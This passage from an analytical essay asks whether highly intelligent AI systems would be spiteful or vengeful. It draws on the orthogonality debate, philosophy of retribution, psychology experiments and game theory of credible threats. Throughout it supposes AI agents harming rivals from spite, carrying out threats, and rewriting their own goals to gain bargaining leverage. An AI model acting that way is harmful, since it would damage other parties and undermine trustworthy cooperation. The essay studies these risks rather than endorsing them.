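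The limit is easy to avoid. Agents in a dispute usually want the thing they are disputing, and a spiteful agent can target the other side's territory, computing power or survival without taking the other side's spite into account. Even the original equations have a solution at any strength of spite if, beyond some point, the other's joy or misery makes no further difference. Mutual spite is therefore not a contradiction, although the equations may then have several solutions.

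### Whether a rational agent would see that spite is arbitrary

A goal can be consistent even if nobody has good reason to pursue it. Moral realists think some things are objectively good or bad, regardless of what anyone wants, and some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice this.

Critics of this argument can draw on a well-known example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom discusses. A man cares about the pleasures and pains in his future, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

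A realist can say something similar about spite. Suppose A can suffer and regards its own suffering as bad. A knows that B's suffering is the same kind of thing, but treats it as a reason for an action. Treating the suffering differently because it is B's looks as arbitrary as treating it differently because it is Tuesday. An agent that reasons well about everything else should notice this, just as it would notice a gap in a proof. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that AI systems and people will agree on them. A system that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt good values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

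In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at reaching given goals. But they argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would need a more general intelligence, which can step back from a task and ask what matters. They imagine a system built to win at Go that considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and ask why a system that can think so far outside the game would never wonder whether winning at Go is important. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that the battle is no longer worth fighting. By the same reasoning, an AI that could rethink its whole approach to a negotiation could ask whether B's losses are worth anything.

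Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such an AI could ask the question but would need a standard to answer it. Its only standard is its present goals, and by those goals B's losses are highly valuable. More intelligence would not necessarily lead it to agree with people about what is better. Intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, and if "better" means "better by A's own goals", the belief that A would do better to leave B alone is false.

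Moral realism could supply another standard, but Häggström argues that it is not enough by itself. Intelligent agents would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make them act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. He admits, however, that his argument assumes stable final goals are possible, which they might not be if the combination held.

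Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it. About 45 per cent took the opposite view. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27 per cent would favour both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.

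Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligent AI moral. He considers people who understand morality very well, perhaps even professors of ethics, but feel no inclination to do what they say is right. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but say that they aren't making a genuine moral judgement when they call something wrong. An AI could similarly write an excellent book on why spite is wrong and go on hurting B. An internalist would conclude that the AI did not really mean what it wrote, but that would not stop the AI from hurting B.

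Bostrom has a simpler reply to the Tuesday example. He is willing to grant that the man is irrational, since the man could still be brilliant at planning and prediction. If full rationality also requires sensitivity to moral reasons, then an agent can be extremely intelligent without being fully rational. This conclusion follows partly from how Bostrom defines intelligence. But B needs to know what A will do, and whether philosophers would call A rational makes little difference to B.

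His reply assumes that an agent can acquire this kind of skill without acquiring moral insight and caring about it. Dung reports a challenge to this from the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence about the mental deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to morally important features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. If he is right, training a highly capable system without moral sensitivity may be difficult, though Railton doesn't claim it is impossible. Dung answers that moral sensitivity could still be a form of understanding that leaves the system's goals unchanged.

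The Tuesday example may also be a poor comparison for spite. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, responds to the philosopher Sharon Street, who had defended the man's attitude. On one interpretation Street considers, his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier self is in conflict with his Tuesday self and plots to make it suffer. If that is why he seems irrational, we can't infer much from the example about a spiteful agent whose preferences are stable.

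Even if the realist's argument succeeds, it may not apply to every kind of spite. A moral truth about suffering gives A no direct reason to stop frustrating an AI that feels nothing, only a reason to avoid conflicts that also hurt people or animals. And if the moral truth is that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, an agent that understood it perfectly might lose its general spite but remain vengeful.

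### From possible to likely

These arguments make it hard to deny that a highly intelligent agent could be spiteful, but people who cite the orthogonality thesis often mean something stronger. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, distinguish a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, for more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. In the strong version, an agent could have both in any environment. They reject the strong version because an AI among powerful rivals might rewrite its own goals to gain a bargaining advantage. This could make it more or less spiteful, depending on the rivals.

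Neither version gives the probability that a real AI system will be spiteful. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing spite needs to know how often the methods developers use would produce it. The image of a graph with two axes can obscure this need, because it shows which combinations of intelligence and spite are possible but not how common they are. The possible combinations also include high intelligence with no spite.

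Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. Armstrong expects real developers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and thinks the main lesson for them is that intelligence alone will not guarantee good ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis as the modest claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to test AI systems for spite, but it doesn't show how likely the tests are to find any.

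Some critics of the thesis also confuse the question of which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible with the question of which are likely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study the behaviour of robots and AI systems, presents its results as a challenge to the thesis. It interprets them as showing that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense and so are unlikely to turn the world into paperclips. Such results may well be evidence about what current training tends to produce, but they can't show that other combinations are impossible.

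*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But Bostrom observes that an intelligent species that evolved to live in groups might well resent free-riders, as people do, whereas an artificial mind need not. If an AI's intelligence did come with values like those of evolved animals, the AI might therefore be more likely to be vengeful.

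*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models consistently show a good understanding of morality, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. It accepts that a system's goals may still generalise in unintended ways in unfamiliar situations. This understanding should prevent many accidents in which an AI misreads a request. It is weaker evidence against spite, because a spiteful agent may understand perfectly well what others want.

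Dung's evidence from reinforcement learning bears more directly on how developers build AI. Developers using this method choose a rule for scoring a system's behaviour, and training makes the system better at earning a high score. Dung notes that the method works for many kinds of rules, including pointless ones. Some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly. A developer could presumably reward a system for a rival's losses in the same way. However, Dung leaves open whether training on any such rule could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligent AI. Even if it could, the likelihood of spite would depend on which rules developers choose, what else the systems learn from, and whom they compete against.

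## Whether vengefulness rests on mistakes that intelligence corrects

A generally spiteful agent needs no beliefs about what its victims have done, so learning more about them gives it no reason to stop. A vengeful agent, however, has to believe that somebody did something wrong and was to blame for it, and it often also expects hurting the culprit to put something right. If one of these beliefs is false, an agent that reasons well should notice, and its wish for revenge should weaken. This is the strongest argument for expecting smarter agents to be less vengeful, and psychologists have tested parts of it on people.

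### What payback is supposed to restore

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* that vengefulness rests on mistakes. She holds that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that an angry person can hope to gain from the suffering in two ways. As Prospect's review of the book describes them, someone on the "road of payback" assumes that the suffering helps to restore what was damaged, while someone on the "road of status" aims to undo a humiliation by bringing the wrongdoer lower still.

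Nussbaum regards the idea that an offender's suffering undoes the harm as magical thinking. A murderer's pain does not bring back the victim. A buyer that pays $10 to wipe $50 from a cheating seller's account still has a junk dataset and has lost another $10. In a passage quoted in Thomason's review of *Anger and Forgiveness*, Nussbaum asks why an intelligent person would think that hurting the offender cancels her own pain. A refund would restore something, but a buyer that wanted only a refund would not care whether the seller suffered.

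The road of status involves no such mistake. If the buyer cares only about its position relative to the seller, then spending $10 to destroy $50 improves that position by $40. Nussbaum objects that people who think this way care too much about rank. She makes the same distinction in the abstract of *Transitional Anger* (2015), where she calls anger irrational in some cases because of "futile magical thinking" and in others because of "defective values". More intelligence should help with magical thinking. Whether it helps with defective values depends on whether it changes what an agent ultimately wants, which defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis dispute.

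Nussbaum allows for a third reaction, which she calls Transition-Anger, in which someone thinks that an act was outrageous and that something must be done about it, but does not want payback. The New Rambler's *Forgive and Forget* objects that she defines ordinary anger wrongly, and that it is not so much a desire for payback. That may be right about anger, but her argument still applies to vengefulness, which is defined here as a desire to harm wrongdoers.

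The Stoic philosopher Seneca made an early version of this argument in *On Anger*, written in the first century. He takes from Plato the principle that a wise man punishes to prevent future wrongs, because nobody can undo past ones. He adds that wrongdoers act from error, and that anyone who hates people for their errors will have to hate himself too. He concludes that a judge should punish without anger, as a doctor treats a patient.

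Seneca's wise man can still be harsh. He executes criminals in public to frighten others, and he will avenge his murdered father because it is his duty. Reason, Seneca writes with apparent approval, sometimes "silently and quietly wipes out whole households", including the wives and children of the state's enemies. An agent that cured itself of vengefulness in Seneca's way would stop punishing once punishment no longer served a purpose. Until then, it might be as destructive as a vengeful agent, and would probably plan better.

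Seneca also gives a reason to doubt that correcting a mistake always removes the desire to punish. He tells of a commander, Piso, who sentenced a soldier to death for returning from leave without his comrade, assuming that the soldier had killed him. As the executioner raised his sword, the comrade appeared. Piso then had both men executed, along with the centurion who had stopped the execution. Learning that the soldier was innocent only led Piso to invent new charges. Someone like Piso wants to punish first and then finds reasons, and greater intelligence might only have helped him find better ones.

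### Whether deserved suffering is good in itself

Some philosophers deny that the wish to see wrongdoers suffer involves any mistake. *Retributivism*, an encyclopedia entry by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, sets out the theory that punishment is justified when, and only when, the person punished deserves it. Moore is one of the theory's best-known defenders. Retributivists hold that giving the guilty what they deserve is good in itself, not because of anything it causes, though they may welcome lower crime as a side effect.

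Nussbaum's question about what payback restores doesn't count against retributivists, because they don't claim that it restores anything. Moore points out that every ethical theory has to stop giving further reasons at some point. A utilitarian, who thinks we should produce as much happiness as possible, can't say what further good happiness leads to. If that is no objection to utilitarianism, retributivism can't be faulted for lacking a further purpose either.

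Moore uses an example from Kant to show that people hold this view. An island society is about to disband, and one vicious murderer is still unpunished. No society will remain for punishment to protect, so anyone who still judges that the murderer should be punished seems to be judging on retributive grounds. Critics reply that such judgements come from resentment, envy and sadism, as Nietzsche thought, and so deserve little trust. Retributivists answer that some come from better sources, such as the guilt people feel about their own wrongs.

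Moore admits that little else supports the theory. Retributivists have said that punishment repays a debt to society or restores the moral order, but he thinks most of these phrases are metaphors that repeat the claim that the guilty deserve to suffer. The main exception is the argument that criminals unfairly benefit from other people's restraint without showing any themselves, and that punishment removes this advantage. He says neither side has won the debate and expects neither to win it soon. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* argues that even if we define justice as the retributivist does, a just punishment may be morally wrong.

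Moore distinguishes retribution from revenge because a retributivist wants the guilty punished even if all their victims would prefer mercy. The difference matters less in a negotiation, because an agent that wants a norm-breaker to suffer as an end in itself has a preference for harm and will give something up to satisfy it.

Accurate beliefs would still lead a retributive agent to spare the innocent and, since retributivists want punishment to be proportionate to the wrong, to stop at some point. But knowing more could also give it more people to punish. Moore describes three views of what makes someone blameworthy: the harm done together with the state of mind behind it, the state of mind alone, or character. Two AI systems that could read each other's code might discover cheating that was planned but never carried out, or a readiness to cheat that no occasion had yet triggered. An agent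 that held the first view would have nothing to punish in these cases, because no harm was done, but on the other two views it could find new grounds for a grudge through the same transparency that helps the parties reach a settlement.

### Whether understanding the causes of behaviour reduces blame

Blame might depend on a more basic mistake. People do not blame a hailstorm for the damage it does, because it has no choice. If human choices also result from prior causes, perhaps nobody deserves to suffer for them, and people who understood this would lose the wish for retribution. They could still favour punishment that deters or reforms.

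*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction in four studies. In a survey of 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will supported retributive punishment more. People one standard deviation higher in belief were, on average, 0.24 standard deviations higher in support, or 0.16 after controlling for age, religion, politics and other factors. Belief in free will had no detectable relation to support for punishment aimed at good consequences.

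The other studies tried to change the belief. In one, 46 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick, which rejected free will for half of them and was on an unrelated subject for the rest. They then chose a prison sentence for a man who had beaten another man to death. In the story, treatment had made him almost certain not to reoffend, and more time in prison would deter nobody else. These details remove most of the instrumental reasons to punish, much as making an encounter secret and final does in a laboratory game. Students who had read the passage rejecting free will recommended about five years on average, compared with about ten for the others.

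A further study used articles about brain research that never mentioned free will. Its 88 students chose one of seven increasingly severe sentences for a killer. Those who had read about the brain averaged 3.10 on this scale, compared with 3.83 for those who had read about nuclear power and headache remedies. They also blamed the killer less, and the statistics were consistent with reduced blame leading to the shorter sentences. However, the brain articles weakened belief in free will only marginally in this sample.

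The last study comes closest to testing the effect of real understanding. Students in a ten-week neuroscience course chose a sentence on the first and last days, and their average fell from 3.41 to 2.91, compared with a fall from 3.32 to 3.08 in a geography class. The difference between the two declines was well within what chance would produce, so the study does not show that learning about the brain had any effect. Students who felt they had learned more about the brain became more lenient, but those with higher grades did not.

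From four later studies, reported in *Not the free will worth looking for*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) concluded that challenging people's belief in free will has little or no effect on how they blame and punish. They suggest that such a general belief plays no part when people judge a particular act. Someone judging an assault may consider whether the attacker meant it and whether anybody forced him, without considering whether free will exists. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading or watching arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it, but the analysis found no evidence of further effects, such as changes in how people behave towards others.

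The correlation between believing in free will and wanting to punish has held up better than the experiments. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports it in a much wider range of societies, and also cites experiments in which undermining the belief made people more forgiving and less hateful towards wrongdoers. But the correlation could arise because people who want to punish find it convenient to believe in free will. In *Free to Punish* (2014), Cory Clark and colleagues reported that people expressed more belief in free will after reading about an immoral act than after reading about a neutral one. If that is right, the belief results partly from the wish to punish, as Piso's charges did.

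Even the students who had just read Crick's attack on free will wanted a reformed man to spend about five years in prison, though this would serve almost no practical purpose. A short passage is a weak test. An AI system that could trace a rival's decision to a particular flaw in its training would have a far more detailed explanation than these students had, but that explanation would not settle whether the rival was to blame. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. Clark writes in *Against Retribution* that Moore accepts a wholly naturalistic account of human behaviour and still regards retribution as an intrinsic good. Moore even dismisses sympathy for disadvantaged offenders as a "moral hallucination". Clark thinks he is wrong about this, but the disagreement doesn't come from Moore's ignorance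 of the causes of crime.

### Whether people know what revenge will do for them

A person may also take revenge because she expects to feel better afterwards. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, tested this expectation with a game in which group members could contribute money to a fund that benefited everyone. One player encouraged the others to contribute and then contributed little. Only some participants had the chance to pay to punish this player. People expected punishing to improve their mood, but the punishers felt worse afterwards than those who could not punish. The researchers attribute this partly to brooding, since the punishers kept thinking about the offender after the others had moved on. People also failed to foresee that carrying out a punishment feels different from watching one.

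This is a factual mistake, and an agent that predicted its own reactions accurately would not make it. How much vengefulness would disappear with the mistake depends on why people take revenge. Someone who wants the offender to suffer only so that she will feel better should lose that desire on learning that it doesn't work, but someone who wants the suffering for its own sake learns only that getting it will be unpleasant. Many people would still punish a murderer even if they knew they would sleep badly afterwards. An AI system may have no moods to mispredict, in which case correcting this mistake would not make it less vengeful.

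Revenge is not always disappointing, either. Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), in a review of revenge research that Buhler quotes at length, cite evidence that people feel better about revenge when it has brought about a positive change. That fits an instrumental motive, and people often mention deterrence when researchers ask them to justify their revenge. But Jackson, Choi and Gelfand doubt that deterrence is the real reason.

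The review cites people's readiness to punish in one-off games. It also cites evidence that people deciding how severe a punishment should be pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which is odd if they take revenge to protect themselves.

The point about severity comes from experiments that separately vary the factors relevant to desert and to deterrence. Suppose a fraud earns the culprit $100 and the authorities catch one culprit in four. A fine must exceed $400 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If they catch every culprit, anything over $100 is enough. Someone who cares about deterrence should therefore punish more severely when a crime is hard to detect, but desert provides no reason to do so. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, found that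 the sentences people chose depended heavily on how serious the offence was and much less on factors relevant to deterrence, such as the rate of detection.

People mostly aren't calculating deterrence when they punish, so correcting an overestimate of it would do little to change their behaviour. Macé and colleagues conclude that vengefulness either began as a deterrent and now extends to cases where it deters nobody, or has some other origin. In either case, people seem to want revenge for its own sake and to explain it afterwards as a means to an end. A very reflective person might notice that her reasons don't match her actions. She could then give up the revenge, or still take it and admit that deterrence was never her aim.

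### Hostility that comes from misreading a negotiation

Intelligence is more likely to correct hostility that starts with a misunderstanding. Macé and colleagues mention that human negotiators often make the "fixed-pie error", overestimating how far one side's gain must be the other's loss. They discuss it as an error an AI system might learn by imitating people, but it is also a clear example of a false belief that makes the other party look like an enemy.

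Suppose two AI systems share a data centre and must divide the day and night shifts. A values the nights at 80 and the days at 20, and B values them the other way round. Each gets 50 if they split both shifts evenly, but 80 if A takes the nights and B takes the days. If A assumes that B wants the nights as much as A does, it will expect conflict over them, and may suspect a trick when B offers to give them up. Each side may then treat the other's ordinary bargaining as an attempt to cheat it, and if either is vengeful, an imagined wrong can narrow the bargaining range as much as a real one.

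People make this error even when both sides want exactly the same thing. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose–Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making*, reviewed 32 negotiation experiments that included issues on which both parties preferred the same outcome. About half the time, negotiators failed to realise that their interests were compatible, and in about a fifth of cases they agreed on something that both liked less than an available alternative. Effort can reduce the error. De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000), in *Unfixing the Fixed Pie*, found that negotiators who expected to have to justify their conduct revised their assumptions more and reached better joint agreements.

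An AI system that was good at working out what others want should make this error less often than people do. Correcting it would prevent some quarrels without making either side kinder. If each system in the data centre has a spite of 0.5, it subtracts half of the other's gain from its own. The even split is then worth 25 to each and the trade is worth 40, so they will trade once they understand each other. If each has a spite of 1, both arrangements are worth nothing to either system, and neither has a reason to trade even if it understands the other's wishes perfectly.

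### Whether abler people are less spiteful

If vengefulness rested mainly on mistakes, people who reason better should be less vengeful. The studies that come closest to testing this mostly measure cooperation, which is related to spite but distinct from it.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted participants into groups by their scores on a reasoning test. Participants then played repeated games within their group, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns a player more than cooperating in any single round. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but cooperation rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Small differences in how people responded to a partner's past cooperation built up over many rounds. Agreeableness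 and conscientiousness had only a temporary effect.

This supports the hope that capable agents will settle their disputes, but it doesn't show that more able people are kinder. When the researchers made the games more likely to end soon, so that a good relationship was worth less, the difference between the groups disappeared. If higher-scoring players had cared more about their partners, we would expect some of the difference to remain. They seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them. The games also didn't let anyone pay to hurt a partner in secret, so a vengeful player and a merely prudent one could behave identically.

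Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Skills Affect Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment*, studied about 1,000 trainee truck drivers. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, trainees with better cognitive skills predicted other people's choices more accurately. When they moved second, their response also depended more strongly on whether the first player had cooperated. The result shows that more able people distinguish more sharply between those who treat them well and those who don't. This could lead them to start fewer feuds by accident, or to pursue a justified grudge more reliably. The result doesn't show that they retaliate more, because a second player who refuses to cooperate keeps money that cooperating would have cost, and so has a reason to refuse even without ill will.

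In the same study, the more able trainees were more willing to take calculated risks, such as a gamble with a good average return. This is still short of risk-seeking. But risk aversion widens the bargaining range, so an agent that loses its risk aversion as it becomes more capable has slightly less reason to settle.

Personality questionnaires measure something closer to ill will. Psychologists group three traits as the "dark triad": Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism, and psychopathy (which involves callousness and a lack of remorse). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of the three. This counts equally against the ideas that clever people tend to be villains and that people who lack ability make up for it by exploiting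 others.

These traits are related to spite but are not the same as it. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The Dark Core of Personality*, found a correlation of 0.74 between spitefulness and psychopathy among 1,261 people, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. Even if psychopathy has no correlation with intelligence, the correlation between spitefulness and intelligence could in principle be anything between about −0.67 and 0.67. The extremes are unlikely, but a modest relation in either direction would be easy to miss. Questionnaires also depend on honest answers, and more intelligent people may be better at recognising which answers look bad.

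The clearest evidence of spiteful behaviour comes from games that let players pay to punish each other. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities. Players in groups of four could contribute to a common fund, see what the others had given, and then pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Players in every city punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Boston and Melbourne, they rarely punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. In others they often did, and the threat of punishment raised contributions much less there.

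The researchers call this antisocial punishment, and some of it may be revenge by players who had been punished earlier and guessed who was responsible. Antisocial punishment was more common in places with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. The participants were university students, chosen so that the groups would be comparable in age and education. The experiment did not measure intelligence, so it can't rule out some effect of ability. But it shows that people with similar schooling can differ greatly in how much they spend on hurting people who have done them no wrong, and that the amount varies with the society they live in.

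### How far the human evidence extends

Every participant in these studies had a human brain and a human upbringing. If nearly everyone has some wish to see wrongdoers punished, the studies can show whether intelligence makes that wish stronger or weaker, but not whether a mind that never had it would acquire it by becoming more intelligent. They also cannot easily show whether much greater intelligence would remove the wish, because the range of human intelligence may be too narrow.

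Suppose the correlation between intelligence and vengefulness were −0.1. People three standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly one person in 700, would then be on average only 0.3 standard deviations below the mean in vengefulness. Predicting that a mind a hundred standard deviations above average would have no vengefulness left requires assuming that the relationship stays linear that far out. Nothing in the data suggests that it does, and intelligence that far from the human range may not even be measurable on the same scale.

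The correlation might also come from something other than ability. Abler people tend to get more education and earn more money, so they may feel cheated less often and have less need of a reputation for hitting back. An AI system would not gain those advantages by scoring well on a reasoning test. Its ability would instead go along with whatever its developers did to produce it, which might include a great deal of competition against other systems.

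The human evidence is more useful for ruling out strong claims. If ordinary intelligence were enough to expose revenge as a mistake, it would be hard to explain why able philosophers still defend retribution after decades of argument, or why intelligence has no consistent relation to callousness. An optimist can reply that people are a bad test because they evolved a strong desire to punish that resists correction, whereas an AI system might have only the beliefs that support revenge, without the desire. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the optimist's case depend on how the system acquired its motives.

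## Whether a rational agent carries out its threats

Even an AI system with no human desire to punish might have a use for threats, since a threat that works can prevent an attack without being carried out. But once a threat has failed, carrying it out brings only further losses. An agent that weighs each act by its consequences will not do it, and anyone who can predict this will ignore its threats. A clever agent may therefore see an advantage in becoming one that does carry out its threats, and one way to do that is to acquire a desire for revenge.

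Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step game. Alice first plays either Nice or Mean, and an AI that wants her to play Nice then decides how to respond. They give no figures. Suppose that playing Mean earns Alice $30 and costs the AI $50, and that the AI can then spend $10 to make Alice lose $40. If Alice expected this punishment, she would play Nice, because playing Mean would leave her $10 worse off. But once she has played Mean, the AI has already lost $50, and punishing her would raise its loss to $60. Alice can see that it will not punish her, so she plays Mean.

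Promises fail in the same way. The AI could offer Alice $35 to play Nice, and both would prefer this to what happens otherwise. But once she had played Nice, the AI would do better to keep the $35, and Alice can foresee this.

If the AI expects to deal with Alice again, or if others are watching, it has an ordinary reason to punish her, which is to protect its reputation. Miller and colleagues doubt that this will always be enough, because the immediate gain from breaking one's word may be too large. An agent that can rewrite its own goals also has less to lose, since after cheating Alice it could regain everyone's trust by visibly changing itself. Others know this, so they have less reason to believe that it will protect its reputation.

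### The advantage of being bound

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic answer. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes his earlier claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible choice but to swerve. If the AI could set up a machine that automatically punished Alice for playing Mean, she would play Nice and the machine would never have to run.

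Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits Schelling with showing that someone trying to deter others may benefit from having fewer options, lacking information or being irrational. Derek Parfit gives an example of irrationality helping. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, says he loves his children, and asks the robber to kill them. Taking the drug was rational because no threat can make the man open the safe while he is insane, so the robber may as well leave.

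None of these tactics requires vengefulness. The driver without a steering wheel has no decision left to make, and the drug wears off. But the tactics do require some way to bind oneself, and *Credible Threats* (2025) points out that Schelling takes this for granted in his discussion of threats. Most people who are about to be cheated have no way to do so.

### Anger as a guarantee

Emotions may instead ensure that people carry out their threats. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed this in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and another economist, Robert Frank, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason*. Frank begins with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. As Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells it, the Hatfields took revenge when they had no need to, and this led to revenge on them. A purely rational person would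 have dropped the feud.

Frank argues that anger acts as a commitment. According to *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), anger makes people punish a cheat even when they would calmly decide that the punishment wasn't worth it. Guilt similarly stops people from cheating when they could get away with it. Someone known to have a temper may regret every outburst and still benefit, because other people take care not to provoke them.

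For this to work, others have to notice the anger and believe it. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* tested whether they do, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Proposers saw a written threat and a film clip of an angry or neutral face. They offered more to an angry face when the threat was a demand for 70 per cent of the money, but the face made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which they already found credible. Anger seems to make a threat more convincing only when the words alone are not convincing enough. This is evidence about how people react to anger, and it doesn't show that the angry person would really have turned down the money.

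*Credible Threats* describes how merely stating a threat could make it more likely to be carried out. In its model, players become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and frustration makes them angry. A player who says "I will punish you if you cheat" expects the other player to behave. If the other player cheats anyway, the first player is more disappointed than she would have been without the threat, and will accept a larger loss to take revenge. The other player can foresee this, which makes the threat credible. An agent without anger would gain nothing from stating the threat, because its expectations would not affect how large a loss it would accept to punish someone.

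People do not choose to have tempers, so this evidence shows that vengefulness can be useful, but not that a rational agent would choose it. *Emotions as strategic signals* also objects that Frank has to rely on a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's theory of rationality, and that the criticism of this theory is devastating. Under that version, a rational agent sometimes keeps to a plan that no longer serves its interests.

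### Whether it is rational to do what it was rational to threaten

Gauthier's theory belongs to a debate about nuclear weapons. A country may well prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If it is attacked anyway, retaliating cannot save its cities and would kill huge numbers of civilians on the other side. Philosophers disagreed about whether a country that was right to make the threat would also be right to carry it out.

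Kavka thought that if enough is at stake, it may be right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. He also argued that a rational and good agent cannot form this intention, because it knows it would have no good reason to act on it when the time came. Such an agent would have to corrupt itself first to deter the attack. David Lewis agreed with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains* and added that the moral and practical versions of the puzzle merge when the stakes are high, because someone pursuing good and urgent ends would be wrong to pursue them irrationally.

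Gauthier (1984) took the opposite view, that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, then it is rational to retaliate. Dworkin partly agreed in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. On this view, the AI in the game with Alice can decide to punish Mean without a machine, drug or temper to make it do so.

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn the claim for threats and kept it for promises. He argued that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Suppose the AI promises Alice $35 and she plays Nice. Paying her leaves the AI $35 down, better than the $50 it would have lost without the promise, so it should pay. Suppose instead that it threatens her and she plays Mean anyway. Punishing her leaves it $60 down, worse than if it had never made the threat,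 so it should not punish her. An agent that reasoned this way could make binding promises but would not be threat-ready.

MacIntosh (2013) argues that neither version of Gauthier's theory works. If an agent's aims are unchanged, punishing Alice will defeat them, whatever the agent decided earlier, and so will paying her. He concludes that a rational agent should change its aims. For example, a suspect who would benefit from being able to promise his partner silence must come to care more about keeping promises than about spending less time in jail. Likewise, an agent that would benefit from being able to threaten must come to want to carry out its threats.

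For predicting what intelligent agents will do, the useful question in this dispute is what would have to change before their threats became credible. Which of them deserve to be called rational matters little. If Gauthier was right in 1984, understanding its own situation well is enough to make an agent ready to carry out its threats. If Kavka or MacIntosh is right, the agent has to alter itself, and according to MacIntosh it has to change what it wants.

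### Punishing as part of a policy

An updateless agent comes close to what Gauthier had in mind in 1984. It acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. Before Alice moves, the agent expects a policy of punishing Mean to cost it little, because she will notice the policy and play Nice, whereas a policy of letting Mean pass will cost it $50. It therefore adopts the policy of punishing Mean, and if Alice plays Mean anyway, it punishes her without reconsidering whether punishment still makes sense.

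*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post about a closely related theory, says that agents of this kind can look irrational "in the odd branch", meaning the course of events that their policy makes unlikely. Someone who looks only at what happens after Alice plays Mean will see an agent wasting $10. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that much of the disagreement between supporters of these theories and academic philosophers arises because they ask different questions. The supporters ask what an agent should commit to, while the academics mostly ask which act is best at the moment of choice.

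The updateless agent punishes Alice without wanting her to suffer. It would gain nothing if she lost $40 in an accident. It would also stop punishing if it became convinced that the policy had been bad from the start, which depends partly on how many people the policy could deter. Some Alices may play Mean whatever the AI does, because they hate it, misjudge it or have already committed themselves. Let *q* be the chance of meeting one of them. A policy of not punishing costs the AI $50 every time. A policy of punishing costs it nothing when Alice is deterred and $60 when she isn't, or $60*q* on average, so punishing is the better policy as long as *q* is below five-sixths.

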